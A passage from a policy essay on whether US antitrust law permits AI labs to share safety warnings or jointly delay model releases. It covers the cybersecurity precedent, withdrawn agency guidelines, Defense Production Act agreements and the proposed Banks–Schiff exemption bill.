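Since 2004 similar protection has covered organisations that develop voluntary standards, if they have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could therefore reduce its exposure by admitting outsiders on fair terms, but the three founders would still face triple damages if they used it to hold back competitors.

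The act does not help labs that agree to a pause, because it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow such agreements when labs can show that the restrictions reduce a risk. He would tie the restrictions to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous ability, and require a process that is "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable".

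#### The cybersecurity precedent

Supporters of an AI exemption usually begin with cybersecurity, where competitors once cited similar antitrust concerns as a reason not to share warnings. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing them, but said they did not believe antitrust was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

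Companies remained uncertain, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another, for a cybersecurity purpose. Just Security concedes that the act may have changed little about what was lawful, but argues that it made the law far clearer.

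Some AI safety work may already fall under the act. A warning that attackers are stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) looks like a warning about an ordinary cyber threat, but a warning that a model can help design a biological virus does not. Felstead sees some merit in stretching the existing wording to cover research shared between labs, but would prefer an express provision for AI.

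The cybersecurity act also shows the risk of relying on a temporary law. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it for a short period. In June 2026, according to ArcaMax, political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were still helping to delay a long-term renewal. A draft House bill on AI would extend the act through fiscal 2035.

#### The missing guidelines

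Until December 2024, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally object. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The other covered joint research when at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. If five labs were capable of frontier research, for example, at most two could work together within that zone. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se.

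The agencies said they withdrew the guidelines because they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the case law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into possible new guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

Several groups that replied asked the agencies to address AI. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked the agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition if the partners stick to work such as research, testing and validation. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute also wanted guidance. The agencies had published no guidance on AI security when Just Security reviewed the question in the summer, and antitrust specialists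 were still calling for it in November.

New guidelines would be the easiest remedy, because they need no vote in Congress, and Ferguson's dissent suggests he sees their value. They would probably give in-house lawyers enough confidence to approve shared tests and warnings. But a court hearing a customer's lawsuit wouldn't have to follow them, and the agencies can't use guidelines to overrule the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case.

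### National security as a reason to hold back

O'Keefe's 2020 report *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* examined earlier American cases. Those cases give labs some limited hope that officials will be sympathetic.

In 1942 President Roosevelt approved an arrangement under which the Justice Department would postpone antitrust cases that interfered with war production. In January 1953 President Truman ended a criminal investigation of the major oil companies for national security reasons, and the government brought a civil case instead. In 1949 the government sued to separate the telephone company AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military work, supported the company, and in 1956 the government settled on terms that let AT&T keep Western Electric.

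The same argument failed in 1981, when the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the Justice Department to drop a later case against AT&T because the military depended on its network. William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, refused, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to break itself up.

In each of these episodes, officials were deciding whether to pursue a case of their own, and they had no power to stop customers from suing. The companies were also offering to supply the military with something it needed, such as fuel or telephone lines. Labs that wanted to slow down would have to argue that producing less would make the country safer, which officials who regard AI as a contest with China may find hard to accept. Joint action against Chinese distillation is much closer to the earlier episodes.

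#### Voluntary agreements under supervision

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to help provide for the national defence. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials run the meetings at which the companies draft the agreement, and the Justice Department and the FTC monitor how the companies carry it out. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including those under state law.

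The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 to set up an agreement for makers and distributors of medical supplies during the pandemic. The companies could discuss, under official supervision, where masks and other equipment should go.

A similar agreement for AI labs could cover shared threat reports or a common testing schedule. It would protect the labs from private suits, which a business review letter can't do, and the supervision would ease some of the worry about cartels. A joint slowdown would be harder to include because the government would have to call it a contribution to national defence. An administration willing to do that could probably find a more direct way to impose a slowdown.

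Government supervision does not guarantee that the public will benefit. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, industries wrote codes of fair competition that were exempt from antitrust law once President Roosevelt had approved them. Many of the codes set minimum prices or limited production. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in 1935. Officials who approve hundreds of industry codes, or a few highly technical ones, may have to rely on the industry to tell them what is reasonable.

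### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give labs their own exemption. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) protects two kinds of conduct:

- **Sharing.** Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered AI risk, in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with it.
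- **Delaying or limiting.** Companies may agree to delay or limit AI for the exclusive purpose of reducing covered risks, if they first send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

The bill lists six covered risks: (1) theft or threatening use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; (2) help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons; (3) serious disruption of critical infrastructure; (4) a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or shut down an AI system; (5) AI self-improvement that could lead to one of those dangers; and (6) weaknesses that let outsiders gain access to a model. The fourth and fifth are close to the two concerns Amodei gave in September as reasons for pacing AI.

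The sponsors have mostly talked about China. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), Schiff's office led with distillation and described the second protection as covering delays to the "deployment of high-risk AI models". The bill itself is much broader, because it covers limits on development and training as well as release, and has no separate test for whether a model is high-risk. A joint pause in training could qualify if the labs were genuinely trying to reduce one of the six risks.

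#### How a joint delay would work

An example in Just Security shows why labs might want this. A recent executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release, though earlier reports had suggested 90. Suppose three labs all think 90 days is safer. A lab that waits 90 days alone will launch 60 days after a rival that finishes at the same time and waits only 30. If all three agree to wait, none falls behind the others, but their agreement restricts output.

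Under the bill, the labs could send the Justice Department a notice naming the danger and the extra 60 days, then start at once without approval. If a customer sued, the labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk, though the bill allows other purposes to account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they do.

That condition could cause trouble because labs want to coordinate so that they don't lose customers by being cautious. A plaintiff could quote Amodei's words about not "sacrificing commercial advantage" as evidence of a second, commercial purpose. The labs could answer that avoiding that loss makes the safety measure possible, and a judge might well agree, but they couldn't be certain of that in advance. The protection is also an affirmative defence, so a lab might have to hand over documents and go through much of a lawsuit before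 it could benefit.

Even if labs delayed in good faith, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the delay by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Because those risks include dangerous AI development by China, an attorney general who disliked a pause could argue that it gave Chinese labs time to catch up. The bill might therefore work best for short delays that the current administration supports.

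#### Where the bill is loose

The bill has safeguards against abuse. A company that receives information under it must have reasonable internal controls on how its staff use that information. Customers can still sue over anything outside the exemption. Schiff's office says in a one-page summary (2026) that price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal.

However, the bill's list of forbidden conduct applies only to sharing information, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. This probably wouldn't legalise price-fixing, because an agreement on price isn't a way of delaying or limiting AI. It is less clear whether labs could agree, on safety grounds, to deny their newest models to some group of customers, which could resemble a boycott. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the list to agreements to delay or limit AI as well.

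The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and doesn't require the labs to renew their notice. It also keeps the notices secret, with good reason, since a notice might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. But a customer might never learn that a model was late because three suppliers had agreed to hold it back. Of the three conditions that Felstead proposed for output restrictions, the bill meets only the one about review, and only in part. It would come closer to meeting the other two if it required each notice to be published once the danger had passed, and ended each delay after a fixed period unless the labs justified it again.

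#### What has happened to it

Google and more than a dozen organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, endorsed the bill. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list of supporters that Schiff's office published. In its statement, Google praised sharing threat intelligence and work on standards and benchmarks, but did not mention joint delays.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists no later step. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

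Senators also tried a quicker route through the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Earlier in 2026 they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By the time the effort became public in mid-September, the argument over slowing down AI development had made it much more contentious. No AI exemption appears to have become law through either bill by early December.

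### The labs' request and the administration's reply

In his September essay, Amodei asked for less than some later headlines implied. According to Stan, he wrote that labs would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations and that government mediation would help. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown.

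In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out, so the administration's phrase implies that the labs would use an exemption to secure their position. Ferguson had made a similar point on 15 September, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

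His suspicion is reasonable. Strict rules can cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one, and an exemption would let the large ones agree on how fast to move. Together, the rules and the exemption could leave a few companies sharing a slower and safer market. But timing alone doesn't show that the companies intend this. A company that believed AI was becoming dangerous might also ask for both, since regulation would restrain its competitors and an exemption would let it act before the regulation arrived.

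The administration supports some coordination. In April it promised to help the private sector coordinate against distillation, and the White House Accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety. The administration seems to object mainly to companies deciding among themselves to slow down.

### Who needs an exemption?

The best argument for leaving the law alone is that most useful safety work is already legal. Labs can share tests, report accidents and write open standards under the rule of reason. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room than the debate over a waiver suggests. Lehane's statement that OpenAI needs no exemption for its work with Anthropic and Google supports this view. If labs haven't yet made full use of what the law allows, changing it first seems hard to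 justify.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agreed to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Almost none wanted a special exemption, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), and the most common view was that existing law was adequate but agency guidance would help. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought the government should regulate frontier AI in advance because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.

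The experts were anonymous and the Chamber gave no count, so their replies are a collection of informed opinions, not a survey. One expert objected that agencies shouldn't weigh lost competition against safety at all, and said the 1978 engineers' decision may forbid it. If so, guidance, the popular answer, can reassure labs about conduct that was probably lawful anyway, but it can't make a joint slowdown lawful, which is what the Chamber had asked about.

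Supporters of an exemption base their case on that gap. An article in Just Security argues that public safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason, and that no statement from the agencies can bind private plaintiffs or the states. In cybersecurity, it took 20 months to get from guidance to a statute. The article contends that, at the present speed of AI development, labs will face dangers in the next 20 months that none of them can deal with alone. An exemption would also help smaller developers, which can't afford a long legal review and don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

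Opponents reply that the exemption would go to the companies most able to misuse it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The strongest argument against the exemption applies even if the labs are sincere. Labs that delay a better model can keep charging for the old one, so customers may be unable to tell a sincere slowdown from a profitable cartel. The carmakers in the smog case also had a public reason for working together.

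Congress could reduce much of this disagreement by treating the sharing of warnings separately from joint delays. An exemption for sharing warnings would do customers little harm, since the bill already excludes exchanges of prices and costs, and Meserole's testimony suggests that the law is hindering such sharing. A joint delay deprives customers of something for as long as it lasts, so it needs more than a private notice to the Justice Department. Congress could require officials to approve each delay, set an end date, and publish their reasons once it was safe to do so. Waiting for approval would slow a joint response to an emergency, but each lab could still stop on its own in the meantime.

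Labs would then have to persuade the government that a delay was necessary, much as they would to get a regulation, except that the labs would propose the terms. That could be useful when only they understood the danger, but it would also let them write the first draft of a rule that restricts competition among them.

Article 101 would still apply to a lab that sells in Europe, because the Banks–Schiff bill would permit labs to delay without requiring them to. The European Commission could fine the labs for the agreement's effects on European customers even though Congress had allowed the agreement.
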